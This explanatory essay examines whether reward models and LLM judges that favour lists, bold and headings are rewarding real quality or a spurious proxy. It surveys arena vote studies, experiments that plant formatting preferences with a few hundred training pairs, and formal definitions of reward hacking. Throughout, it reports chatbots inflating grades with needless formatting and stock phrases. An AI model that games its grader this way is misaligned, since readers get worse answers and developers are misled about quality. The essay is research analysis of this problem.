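# When Rewarding the Formatting of AI Answers Is Legitimate and When It Is a Spurious Proxy for Quality

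## How graders come to reward formatting

Formatting is the visible structure of a text, such as headings, lists, bold type, tables, code blocks and emoji. AI chatbots use a lot of it, partly because of how their developers grade them. People, and increasingly other AI models, compare a chatbot's answers and pick the better ones, and developers use these grades to train and rank chatbots. Both kinds of grader tend to favour answers with headings, lists and bold. Some researchers call this preference a bias, which training then exploits. Others reply that structure helps people read, so a good grader should reward it.

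*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. One is the plain sentence "Exercise benefits include better heart health, stronger bones, and improved mood." The other gives the same three benefits in the same order, numbered 1 to 3. It contains the same facts, though it changes "improved mood" to "mood elevation". Is a grader who picks the list making a mistake?

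A grader can have good reason to score a list above prose with the same content. A reader who wants to pick out three items quickly may find them sooner in the list, which makes it the better answer for that reader. Equal content is still a reason to give equal grades, and deciding whether the grader is making a mistake requires knowing where grades come from and what developers do with them.

### Where the grades come from

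Much of what people want from a chatbot can't be checked against an answer key. *Lecture 8*, from a course on training with human feedback, gives the examples of which poem is better and which explanation is clearer. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can write down a precise formula for what people value in an answer, so developers collect people's choices between answers and train on those. These choices are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers want to measure (the target).

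A person sees two answers to the same question and says which is better. Usually the developer records only that choice. If the person picks the exercise list, the developer can't tell from the data whether they chose it for the numbers, for the wording or on a whim.

Training a chatbot takes far more grades than people can supply, so developers build a reward model that learns from human choices how to score any answer, and they use its scores to train the chatbot. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces this method to 2017 work on games and robotics, which researchers extended to written summaries in 2020. Before that, some developers had rewarded text generators for sharing words with a reference text. The generators produced clumsy sentences that scored well, an early case of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without getting better at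 what the score is meant to measure.

A reward model gives each answer a number, but the data contain only wins and losses. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's score.

If the exercise list scores 3 and the plain sentence scores 2, d is 1, and the formula predicts that people will pick the list about 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% for equal scores and 88% for a gap of 2. Only the gap matters, so scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%. Training infers scores from the recorded choices by adjusting the reward model until the winners tend to score above the losers, by margins that fit how reliably they won.

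Developers can also skip the special training and ask a general large language model (LLM) to compare the answers. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the judge's task as predicting which of two outputs a human user would prefer, so the judge replaces the person in the procedure above. Gehrmann regards reward models and automatic evaluation as closely related. Both take in a text and assess its quality. Developers use a reward model's assessments to improve a chatbot directly, and an evaluator's assessments to find out where the chatbot could do better.

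Public arenas rank AI models by visitors' votes. On the best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before then count towards the ranking, and the site turns them into ratings with the same Bradley-Terry model. Each rating here belongs to an AI model instead of a single answer. If voters like lists, models that write lists will rise in the ranking, whatever the voters' reasons.

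### How much people favour formatting

Voters like lists, though how much they like them varies a good deal. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found lists in 38.84% of the winning answers and 31.67% of the losing ones across nearly 50,000 human votes from the arena. The winners were also longer, at about 192 words against 160, so a simple count can't separate a preference for lists from one for length.

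Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did separate them, at least statistically. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, and held length constant when estimating the effect of each feature. In the arena votes, the combination of headings, lists and bold was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher.

The effect of formatting is much smaller in a different dataset. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public collection from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers on a scale from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same question, one standard deviation more of lists and headings was associated with 1.93 extra points, compared with 5.56 for one standard deviation more of length. Ratings for a single question typically spanned 52 points,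 so a two-point difference is small. The median answer in PRISM was only 57 words long, which leaves little for headings to organise.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) ranks the datasets in the same order. On its measure of how strongly votes favour a trait, structured formatting scored 0.17 in the arena data, 0.09 in PRISM, and 0.23 in MultiPref, a third set of human votes. People favoured structured formatting in all three, but how strongly seems to depend on who is voting and what they are shown.

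These are correlations. An answer with headings may also have better-organised content or come from a more capable model, and voters may be responding to that. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure the features cause the choices. They also note, importantly for training, that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause people's choices.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

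A reward model learns from the labels it gets. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the training data of several widely used reward models. When only one of the two answers had list-style formatting, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that could use only formatting would match this rate by scoring the formatted answer about 0.64 higher.

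Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as the choices of human annotators, but humans labelled only part of the collection the examples come from. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) put that collection together for *Skywork-Reward*. According to their table, human labels cover 13,930 of its 81,973 pairs (17%), an older reward model called ArmoRM labelled 59,539, and GPT-4 labelled the other 8,504. The human portion also includes 6,709 safety pairs in which a fixed rule picked the winner, so that refusing a harmful request always beat complying with it. The sample came from version 0.2 of the collection, whose mix may differ a little from these figures. The 65.5% therefore describes what the reward models had to learn from well, but it is a poor estimate of what people like.

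When Zhang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in whether they had a list, it showed almost no preference, choosing the list 50.5% of the time. For bold type, the figure was 98%. The lists in the training data may therefore have won because they came with fuller answers or because they came with bold type. A list is about the easiest thing in a text to detect, and a new reward model trained on these labels is given only the text and the winner, so it can't directly distinguish between these explanations.

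A reward model can evidently pick up a marked preference for formatting from a tiny part of its training data. Zhang and colleagues removed formatted answers from a training set and trained a reward model on the remaining 71,600 pairs. When two answers differed only in whether they used a list, this model preferred the list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, and the figure rose to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Real votes are less consistent than these pairs, and because the researchers had removed the other formatted answers, little in the data countered these preferences.

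Developers can then exaggerate the preference for formatting when they use the scores. Suppose a crowd picks a list over a plain sentence 65.5% of the time. A reward model that has learned this preference perfectly gives the list a score 0.64 higher. If the two answers are otherwise equal, a developer who always keeps the higher-scoring one will keep the list every time, even though the crowd picks the plain sentence about one time in three.

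In practice other things are rarely equal, so the effect is less extreme. Zhang and colleagues had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. With a reward model deliberately trained to favour lists and bold, the share of kept answers containing a list rose from 57.1% to 64.4% as the number of candidates grew, and the share containing bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9%. Both shares also rose with the reward model they had not trained this way. When they trained a chatbot in repeated rounds, with new answers and scores each time, formatting increased more than it did in a single pass. Their explanation is that adding a list is easier than writing a better answer, so the chatbot learns to add lists first.

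A strong preference in a model is not always an exaggeration of a weak human one. When Bharadwaj and colleagues showed reward models pairs of answers with matching content, the models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. When the content is equal, there is little else to choose by, so a human preference that looks mild in ordinary votes can look strong in these comparisons.

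### Two readings of the same preference

On the favourable reading, the grader has learned what readers value. The choices came from readers, at least in the arena and in PRISM, and the preference is in the same direction in each dataset. Chen and colleagues also found that people rated answers with more lists and headings as somewhat more helpful. Developers build reward models to predict people's choices, and a model that ignored formatting would predict these people's choices less accurately.

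On the unfavourable reading, the grader has learned to reward lists whether or not they help, so it will also reward them where they do harm. Bharadwaj and colleagues worry about arguments that need connected prose and lose coherence in bullet points. Human ratings don't settle whether the formatting helped, because text that is easy to read can leave a good impression regardless of its substance, a finding from psychology that Chen and colleagues cite. Zhang and colleagues go furthest, holding that an unbiased reward model should split about 50–50 between two answers that differ only in formatting. This assumes that the formatting is worth nothing to the reader. Zhang and colleagues allow that some of the preference may be a real part of human taste, but argue that it can still cause problems in training.

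The 65.5% figure fits either reading, because a label records which answer won but not why. Which reading is right depends on what the grade is for. Gehrmann points out that evaluation metrics usually measure one narrow quality, while a reward model has to reflect the much broader preferences of the chatbot's users.

In the exercise question, if the grade is supposed to measure whether the health claims are true, the sentence and the list should get the same grade, and preferring the list is an error. If the grade is supposed to predict how visitors to an arena will vote, a grader that ignores the list format will be wrong more often than necessary. Training a chatbot is harder, because the chatbot will apply what it learns from this question to thousands of others, including some where numbered points would break up an explanation that the reader needs whole. In training, rewarding the list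 is legitimate to the extent that the grader can also recognize when a list doesn't help.

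## When rewarding formatting counts as reward hacking

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues wrote that high-ranking chatbots on public leaderboards "tend to hack the evaluators" by using formats that graders like. They changed this to "exploit evaluator biases" in the version they published a year later at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Whether either accusation is fair depends on what "reward hacking" means. People use the term for a preference in the grader, a bad choice of what to grade, and something a chatbot learns to do in training.

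### Preference, target and exploitation

A grader's preference exists whether or not anyone trains a chatbot on its choices. For example, an LLM judge may prefer the numbered list of exercise benefits to the plain sentence, and that preference may be sound.

A badly chosen target is the developer's mistake. Suppose a developer wants accurate health advice but trains a reward model to predict arena votes. The reward model could predict those votes perfectly, including votes that answers won because of their formatting, and still be the wrong thing to train on.

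Formatting becomes a case of reward hacking only when the chatbot being trained earns higher grades by adding formatting that doesn't help its readers or that gets in their way. A grader's preference for formatting makes this possible but isn't itself reward hacking, and the chatbot may never exploit it.

Researchers don't always distinguish a flawed grader from a chatbot that exploits it. Zhang and colleagues use "reward hacking" both for a chatbot that games a reward model and for a reward model that picks up shortcuts from its own training data. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator. How much a chatbot can gain by exploitation does depend on the grader's flaws, but by this definition a grader that gives higher grades for bold type would be a case of hacking before anyone had trained anything on its grades.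 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls it misspecification when the grades rank answers differently than the developer's real objective would, and hacking when training shifts a chatbot towards answers that score high but are worse by that objective.

The LessWrong post *confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that nobody can diagnose this kind of exploitation just by looking at a finished model, because it's a relation between the model, the reward it trained on and the reward its developers wanted. A chatbot that answers everything in bullet points may have learned to do so from a reward model or from human-written examples, or it may be following an instruction from the company that deployed it. The post also gives the overuse of a single word, such as "genuinely", as a trivial case of exploitation. Too much bold type could be trivial too, so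 calling it hacking doesn't settle how much it matters.

### Goodhart's law in a small example

Goodhart's law could apply to rewarding formatting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) states the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to work by the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975.

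Let f be the amount of formatting in an answer, and suppose its value to the reader is 2f − f². The first few headings and lists help a lot, further ones help less, and eventually they get in the way. The grader, however, simply adds f to the grade.

| Formatting (f) | Worth to the reader (2f − f²) | Added to the grade (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
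| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 |

Up to f = 1, the grade and the benefit rise together, so training a chatbot on the grade improves it. From f = 1 to f = 2, the grade keeps rising while the benefit falls back to zero. At f = 3, the answer has the highest grade in the table, but the reader would have been much better off with no formatting.

Suppose the grader compares a plain answer with a formatted one. The plain answer's content is worth 1 more, and the formatted answer has f = 1.5. Their true values are 1 and 0.75, so the plain answer is better, but their grades are 1 and 1.5, so the grader picks the formatted one. Formatting in this example is never worth more than 1, so it should never outweigh a content advantage of 1, but the grader picks the formatted answer whenever f is above 1.

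The same grader can also value formatting too little. At f = 0.5, the formatting is worth 0.75 to the reader, but the grader gives it only 0.5. If a plain answer has content worth 0.6 more, the grader picks it even though the formatted answer would serve the reader better. One simple preference can therefore be too weak for lightly formatted answers and too strong for heavily formatted ones.

Zhang and colleagues give two real examples that resemble the choice between the plain answer and the formatted one. In the first, a user asks how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 ranked answer B above answer A, but reversed the ranking after the researchers put parts of A in bold. Both answers reach the correct 148.51 metres, and Zhang and colleagues consider B only slightly more rigorous, so a reader who found the bold helpful could reasonably agree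 with GPT-4. GPT-4's choice is harder to defend in the second example, which is about the last word anyone will utter at the end of the world. The reformatted answer overtook one that the researchers considered deeper, even though it had lost a sentence of content in the reformatting. These examples are illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often such reversals happen.

They are also mistakes by a grader, if they are mistakes, and no chatbot has learned anything from them yet. Gao and colleagues studied what happens when a developer relies on an imperfect grader more and more heavily. Since human grades are expensive, they let a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then used best-of-n sampling, keeping the highest-graded of n answers. As n grew, the small model's grades kept going up, while the large model's first rose and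 then fell. The large model's score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants and d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the chatbot would ordinarily write. (Technically, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) With α = 2 and β = 1 this is 2d − d², the same curve as in the formatting example. The researchers arrived at the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then checked that it held up to 60,000.

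The resemblance is only in the shape, since d here covers every kind of change in the answers and the "true" score comes from another model. Still, the result is evidence that a real grader can be reliable over some range and unreliable beyond it. More training data for the grader helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, which rises by only about 40% over this 500-fold range.

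In the mildest form of Goodhart's law, called regressional, the grade is the true value plus unrelated noise, and selecting for higher grades still improves the true value, but by less than the grade rises. If both follow a normal distribution with equal spread, half of any increase in the grade is real improvement and the other half is noise. So if a grader's taste for formatting were pure noise, harmless to readers and unrelated to anything they value, selecting on it would waste effort without making answers worse. The true score would fall only if there were another problem, such as formatting that does harm in large amounts.

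### A definition that catches nearly every grader

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, and it is about what could happen. They compare policies. For a chatbot, a policy is its whole way of answering, meaning how likely it is to give each possible answer to each question. Write G(π) for the average grade of a policy π and T(π) for its average true reward. The grade and the true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

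G(π) < G(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the grade but lowers the true reward. In the formatting example, increasing f from 1 to 1.5 is such a change, because it raises the grade from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the benefit from 1 to 0.75.

It is hard to find a grader that passes this test, because even one that ranks every pair of answers correctly can be hackable. Suppose the chatbot can never go above f = 1. More formatting is always better within this range, so the grader ranks every pair of answers correctly. But the chatbot can vary the amount of formatting from answer to answer. If it always uses f = 0.5, its average grade is 0.5 and its average benefit is 0.75. If it uses f = 1 in 60% of its answers and no formatting in the rest, both averages are 0.6. The change raises the average grade but lowers the average benefit, so the grader is hackable.

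Skalse and colleagues prove that if a chatbot can adjust its probabilities freely, even within a narrow range, a grader is immune to reward hacking only if it gives every policy the same grade or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. They also show that considering only policies with high grades doesn't help.

A grader that ignores formatting is hackable too. Suppose one answer has ideal formatting, which adds 1 to its value, and another is plain but has content worth 0.5 more. The first is better overall, but the grader scores them 0 and 0.5, so training on its grades could move a chatbot from the better answer to the worse one. Anyone who objects to a preference for lists because it makes a grader hackable would therefore also have to object to a grader without that preference.

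An imperfect grader can be unhackable when the choice of policies is limited. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning only two of them never ranks a worse cleaning job above a better one. A reward for cleaning only the attic can, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A reward can safely leave something out if the omission can't outweigh any difference the reward does measure. Similarly, a grader that ignores formatting would cause no reversals in the example if any answers that differed in content did so by at least 1, and formatting never went past f = 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies there is some imperfect but unhackable reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem. Two policies that behave differently are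 not enough, since with only two, a useful reward either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. The definition counts every possible change of policy, however unlikely training is to produce it. They suggest ignoring changes that reduce the true reward by less than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, going from f = 1 to f = 1.5 would no longer count, because the reader loses only 0.25, but going from f = 1 to f = 2 still would.

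Another way to make the definition less strict is to consider only the policies that a chatbot passes through in training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) does this for graders that simply accept or reject an answer, and its result distinguishes hacking from a mere rise in the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a grader accepts 40% of a chatbot's answers at the start of training, 30% rightly and 10% wrongly. By the end it accepts 80%, half of them wrongly. The chatbot now gives good answers 40% of the time, up from 30%, so the true reward has risen along with the grade, even though the share of accepted answers that don't deserve it has doubled from 25% to 50%. Likewise, a chatbot can use more needless bullet points while getting better overall.

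### A definition that lets moderate excess pass

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) objects that almost nothing passes the Skalse test. It argues that a definition of reward hacking has to exclude rewards that were never sensible, since nobody would say that a chatbot had hacked a reward for being unhelpful. The definition also has to specify how bad the result must be, because an imperfect reward can be expected to produce mediocre results.

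They do both jobs by reference to a base policy, which for a chatbot is normally the version that exists before training on grades begins. A grade is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the answers that this starting version gives. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimised for such a proxy, ends up below the starting version:

T(π) < T(π_base).

Their example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. When the researchers optimised for it, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps to the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway sped up, but the drivers stuck behind the self-driving cars never arrived. Optimising a proxy also backfired in a chatbot experiment that again used a large reward model as the measure of true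 quality. Training without any restraint lowered the chatbot's score on that measure from 16.37 to 9.16.

Suppose the starting chatbot gives half its answers no formatting and the other half a little, at f = 0.2. More formatting means more benefit in this range, so the grade is a reasonable proxy. After training, the chatbot counts as hacking only if the benefit falls below the starting average of 0.18, which requires f to exceed about 1.91. A chatbot at f = 3 is therefore hacking, but one at f = 1.5 isn't, even though its readers would be better off with less formatting and the grader has been rewarding it for adding more. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and the two differ widely in this example.

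Whether training counts as hacking also depends on where the chatbot starts. Suppose the starting version formats well, with half its answers at f = 0.6 and half at f = 1. Its average benefit is then 0.92, so training it up to f = 1.5 is hacking because the benefit falls to 0.75. The grader and the finished chatbot are the same as before. If the starting answers are instead spread evenly around f = 1, the correlation between grade and benefit is zero and the definition doesn't apply. A real grader would also respond to content, which would usually create some correlation. The starting point matters in practice because many chatbots, including one that Zhang and colleagues tested, already format heavily before the training in question begins.

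Comparing a model with its starting version makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether the training was worth doing, but a reader has less reason to care. If a chatbot used to write dense, unbroken paragraphs and now chops everything into fragments, its answers are still hard to read, even if the paragraphs were worse.

### Newer definitions

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, draw the line in between. They consider methods like best-of-n sampling, where a developer can adjust how much the method relies on the grade. Hacking begins at the "hacking threshold", the setting beyond which the true reward falls while the grade keeps rising. In the formatting example this threshold is f = 1, so the chatbot at f = 1.5 counts as hacking even though it is better than the version that used almost no formatting.

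They prove that for a broad class of these methods, including best-of-n, the true reward can change direction at most once as the developer turns the dial. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They reserve "reward hacking" for a rise followed by a fall. A chatbot whose formatting was ideal from the start would only get worse, which they call immediate decline. This definition seems the most useful of the three for judging whether a grader pushes formatting too far, because it marks the point where more reward for formatting stops helping readers. Applying it requires measuring the benefit to readers at several settings.

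Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use a broader working definition, under which a chatbot is hacking if it raises its score without improving its answers. This includes useless but harmless formatting, which none of the formal definitions would count by itself. They treat it as a practical sign of hacking when the score on an outside benchmark falls while the reward model's score rises, and they found this in counselling and creative writing. When they trained on the reward model alone, the counselling benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, and the writing benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

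Some of the habits Baldo and colleagues found would be hard to object to in a single answer. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". They point out that opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless but opening most replies that way isn't. Headings may likewise be fine in one answer but tiresome in every answer. A grader that sees one answer at a time, or two side by side, can't detect this repetition. The simple example doesn't account for it either, because it assigns a value to each answer's formatting separately.

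*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines linguistic reward hacking as satisfying the wording of a grading criterion while violating its meaning. For example, if a rubric asks for a clearly organised answer, a chatbot might add three headings to a four-sentence answer. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes models that shift their effort towards whatever the grader rewards from models that make their answers harder to grade accurately. Adding lists and bold type is usually the first kind of behaviour, but formatting could also make grading harder, for instance if a tidy table drew attention away from a wrong number in it. The paper's account of how models come to make grading harder is still a conjecture.

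### What Zhang and colleagues showed

Zhang and colleagues made reward models favor lists or bold text by including preference pairs that favored that formatting in the training data. The smallest amount they tried, roughly 100 pairs or 0.14% of the data, was enough to make a reward model that had been almost indifferent to lists prefer them 71.5% of the time. Ten times as many pairs raised this only to 79.5%. Bold needed more pairs, as the smallest amount shifted that preference by only 3.5 percentage points.

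The researchers then trained chatbots using scores from a reward model they had deliberately biased toward bold and lists. They started from a chatbot that rarely used bold and compared a single pass of training (offline), three rounds with fresh answers each time (iterative), and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also collects fresh answers during training. The table shows the share of the finished chatbot's answers that contained bold and lists, its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

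| Chatbot | Bold (%) | Lists (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| Offline | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| Iterative | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 |

Formatting increased with every training method, and bold increased far more when the grader kept scoring the chatbot's new answers during training. This is good early evidence that training amplifies a grader's preference for formatting. A chatbot rewarded for using bold will use more of it, and the grader will then score answers that contain more bold.

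There is much less evidence that answers got worse. The AlpacaEval win rate roughly tripled under iterative training, but that benchmark uses GPT-4 as its judge, and GPT-4 also strongly favors formatting, so part of the gain may reflect the same bias. The benchmark's length adjustment doesn't correct for bold text. Mathematics scores, which don't depend on a judge's preferences, rose slightly with two of the methods and fell by about three points with PPO. Scores on harder mathematics and on programming barely changed. None of these tests measures whether readers got more or less from the answers, which is where excess formatting would do harm.

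The experiment doesn't establish hacking under the Laidlaw definition, because nobody showed that the chatbots ended up worse than they began. It doesn't meet the Khalaf definition either, because it doesn't locate a peak in the benefit to readers. The reward models are certainly hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, but that definition covers nearly all reward models.

The planted preference may not explain all of the growth either. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues list an earlier chatbot that began from the same starting point and went through a similar iterative process, with a reward model trained on more data. It used bold in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of the chatbots trained on the planted preference, so ordinary preference data can evidently produce a lot of bold without a planted preference.

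### Is a preference for formatting reward hacking?

The case for saying that it is goes roughly like this:

1. Graders prefer formatted answers to plain ones with the same content.
2. Formatting adds nothing to the quality of an answer.
3. Training on the grades makes chatbots use more formatting.
4. So chatbots earn higher grades without giving better answers.
5. Earning higher grades without giving better answers is reward hacking.

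Many graders prefer formatted answers, but not all do, and the preference depends on the feature. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one model chose the bold version of an answer only 37.5% of the time, and another chose the version with emoji 15% of the time. Efforts to remove a preference can also leave the opposite one, as *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found for length. Several recent reward models penalised long answers so heavily that they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. A developer therefore has to measure whether a particular grader favours or penalises a feature.

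The argument depends mostly on the claim that formatting adds nothing to quality. That claim is also the hardest to defend, since even the exercise list could help a reader without adding a fact. A weaker claim, that graders reward formatting beyond the point where it helps, is plausible and is enough for the argument. But showing that a grader prefers the formatted half of a matched pair doesn't establish it. In the example, the grader prefers more formatting at every level, including the levels where that preference is correct.

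There is good evidence that training increases formatting, but successful training would also increase it if the chatbot had started with too little. The chatbot in the experiment above used bold in fewer than one in 200 answers at the start. Nobody asked readers whether that was too little or whether 27% was too much.

Showing that grades rose without better answers therefore requires a measure of quality that doesn't reflect the grader's preferences. Baldo and colleagues come closest to supplying one, since scores on their outside benchmarks fell as the reward model's scores rose. When they penalised the habits that the reward model seemed to favour, the counselling score near the end of training was 3.84 instead of 3.39. But those habits ranged from stock phrases to problems with the content of the advice, so the result is little evidence about formatting in particular.

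Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether higher grades without better answers are enough to qualify. For Baldo and colleagues, they are. Skalse, Laidlaw, Khalaf and their respective colleagues require something to get worse, though they disagree about what it must be worse than. By their definitions, someone who thinks formatting is useless but harmless should call its spread a waste of training rather than reward hacking.

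Even if every step held, the argument's conclusion would apply to chatbots trained on the grades, not to the preference itself. A developer can use a grader with this preference and stop training before it does harm. In the example, training with this grader would push a chatbot to f = 3 if left unchecked, but would give readers the best possible answers if stopped at f = 1.

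## Four ways formatting can relate to quality

Only some formatting adds to the quality of an answer. A grader has good reason to reward a table that the user requested or numbered steps in a recipe, but not a heading over a single number.

### Part, aid, clue and decoration

We can find out what a piece of formatting contributes by imagining the answer without it, with the question, the reader and the words unchanged.

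If the user asked for the formatting, it is part of the task, and an answer without it fails to do what they asked. The request can be explicit, as in "put these dates in a table", or implicit, as when someone asks for a letter and expects the result to look like one.

Formatting is an aid when nobody asked for it but removing it makes the reader do worse at their task. Without the formatting, they might take longer to find a fact, lose their place or misunderstand how two points relate.

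If the reader does no worse without the formatting, it may still be a clue to the answer's quality. Careful writers may use headings more often than careless ones, and a grader can then learn something about the rest of the answer from the headings, even though they don't improve it. Formatting that does none of these things is decoration.

| Relation | Did the user ask for it? | Does it help the reader? | Does it go with better content? |
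|---|---|---|---|
| Part | Yes | | |
| Aid | No | Yes | |
| Clue | No | No | Yes |
| Decoration | No | No | No |

A blank cell means that either answer is possible. Numbered steps can help a cook and also be a sign that a careful person wrote the recipe. A grader that rewards them for both reasons gives credit twice for the same numbering.

Formatting can also make an answer worse, as when a user asks for prose and gets a list. Its effect depends on the reader too. Numbered steps in a recipe help someone cooking the dish but add nothing for someone who only wants to know whether it contains nuts.

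### Which of these a grader should reward

A grader should reward formatting that is part of the task, unless the grade measures something narrower, such as truth. Rewarding it is also legitimate in training, because a chatbot that learns to supply a table when users request one has become better at following requests. Requested tables remain just as useful however often the chatbot produces them.

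Rewarding an aid is legitimate when the grade is supposed to measure usefulness, and only in proportion to how much the aid helps. An aid can also keep its value in training, but because of Goodhart's law, the reward has to depend on how much the aid helps, not on whether it is present. Some aids also become less effective the more they are used. Bold works by contrast, so it no longer shows the reader where to look when half the sentences are bold.

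Clues are different because training tends to make them uninformative. Suppose half the writers on an advice site are careful. Their care leads them to put headings in 80% of their answers, while careless writers put them in 20%. A grader who has no time to check the content can reasonably infer that an answer with headings has an 80% chance of coming from a careful writer. Now suppose the site starts paying writers according to their grades. Adding headings takes seconds, so the careless writers add them too, without becoming any more careful. Once they use headings as often as the careful writers do, an answer with headings has only a 50% chance of coming from a careful writer, the same as any other answer.

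In chatbot training the clue is weak from the start, because the answers being graded often come from the same chatbot, so headings can't show that a better writer produced one of them. Headings may still accompany a fuller attempt at the question, but only until the chatbot learns to add them to everything. Rewarding a clue is therefore defensible for a quick estimate of quality when the writers don't respond to the grades, but not in training, where the chatbot does respond.

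A clue can also be false from the start. For example, a grader may take neatness as a sign of a good writer even if the two were never correlated. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of biases towards surface features that are associated with perceived competence but don't necessarily reflect how well an answer does its task.

Decoration deserves no reward, but graders needn't penalize it if it is harmless. People may simply enjoy an attractive page, though, and if the grade is supposed to include their enjoyment, formatting that provides it counts as an aid.

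### Six cases

Numbered steps in a recipe help a cook who has looked away to chop an onion find their place again, which makes them an aid to the reader. If the user asked for step-by-step instructions, the numbered steps are also part of the task. A grader should reward them in either case.

Suppose a user wants to know how three laptops differ in price, weight and battery life. A table is an aid here because the reader can look down the price column and ignore the rest, while in prose they would have to pick the prices out of several sentences. The table helps less if the user asked which laptop to buy, because they would have to work out a recommendation and the reasons for it themselves.

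**A translation with bold added.** A translator puts key phrases in bold that were plain in the original. A translation should be faithful, and the bold adds emphasis the author didn't choose. In a contract or a witness statement, that could affect how people interpret the text. A grader should therefore mark the bold down, even though it may help someone skimming. If the original had bold in the same places, keeping it would be part of the task, and a grader should mark down a translation that dropped it.

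**A one-number answer under headings.** A user asks how many days there are in a leap year, and the chatbot answers 366 under the headings "Overview", "Calculation" and "Conclusion". There is nothing to organise, so the headings are at best decoration that the reader has to look past to find the number. Headings can also mislead by suggesting work that nobody did. Zhou and colleagues illustrate what they call beauty bias with an answer that wrongly puts 0.11 above 0.9, under a bold "Analysis Summary" label. Bold can still be useful in a longer calculation, such as the one about the building's shadow, where it could help the reader find the result among the working.

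**A flawed proof set out neatly.** Numbered steps make even a flawed proof easier to check, because a reader can point out, for example, that step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. The layout helps this reader but misleads one who takes neatness as a sign of rigour. If the grade measures whether the proof is valid, the layout should earn no credit.

A grader may accept the flawed proof because it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to see what is wrong, not because the formatting swayed it. Zhou and colleagues call this judgment error and distinguish it from judgment bias, in which an irrelevant feature sways the grader. One way to tell them apart is to show the grader the same proof in a plain paragraph. If it now rejects the proof, the layout made the difference. Otherwise, it probably can't see the flaw. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark similarly measures bias only on comparisons that the grader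 got right before the researchers added the irrelevant feature.

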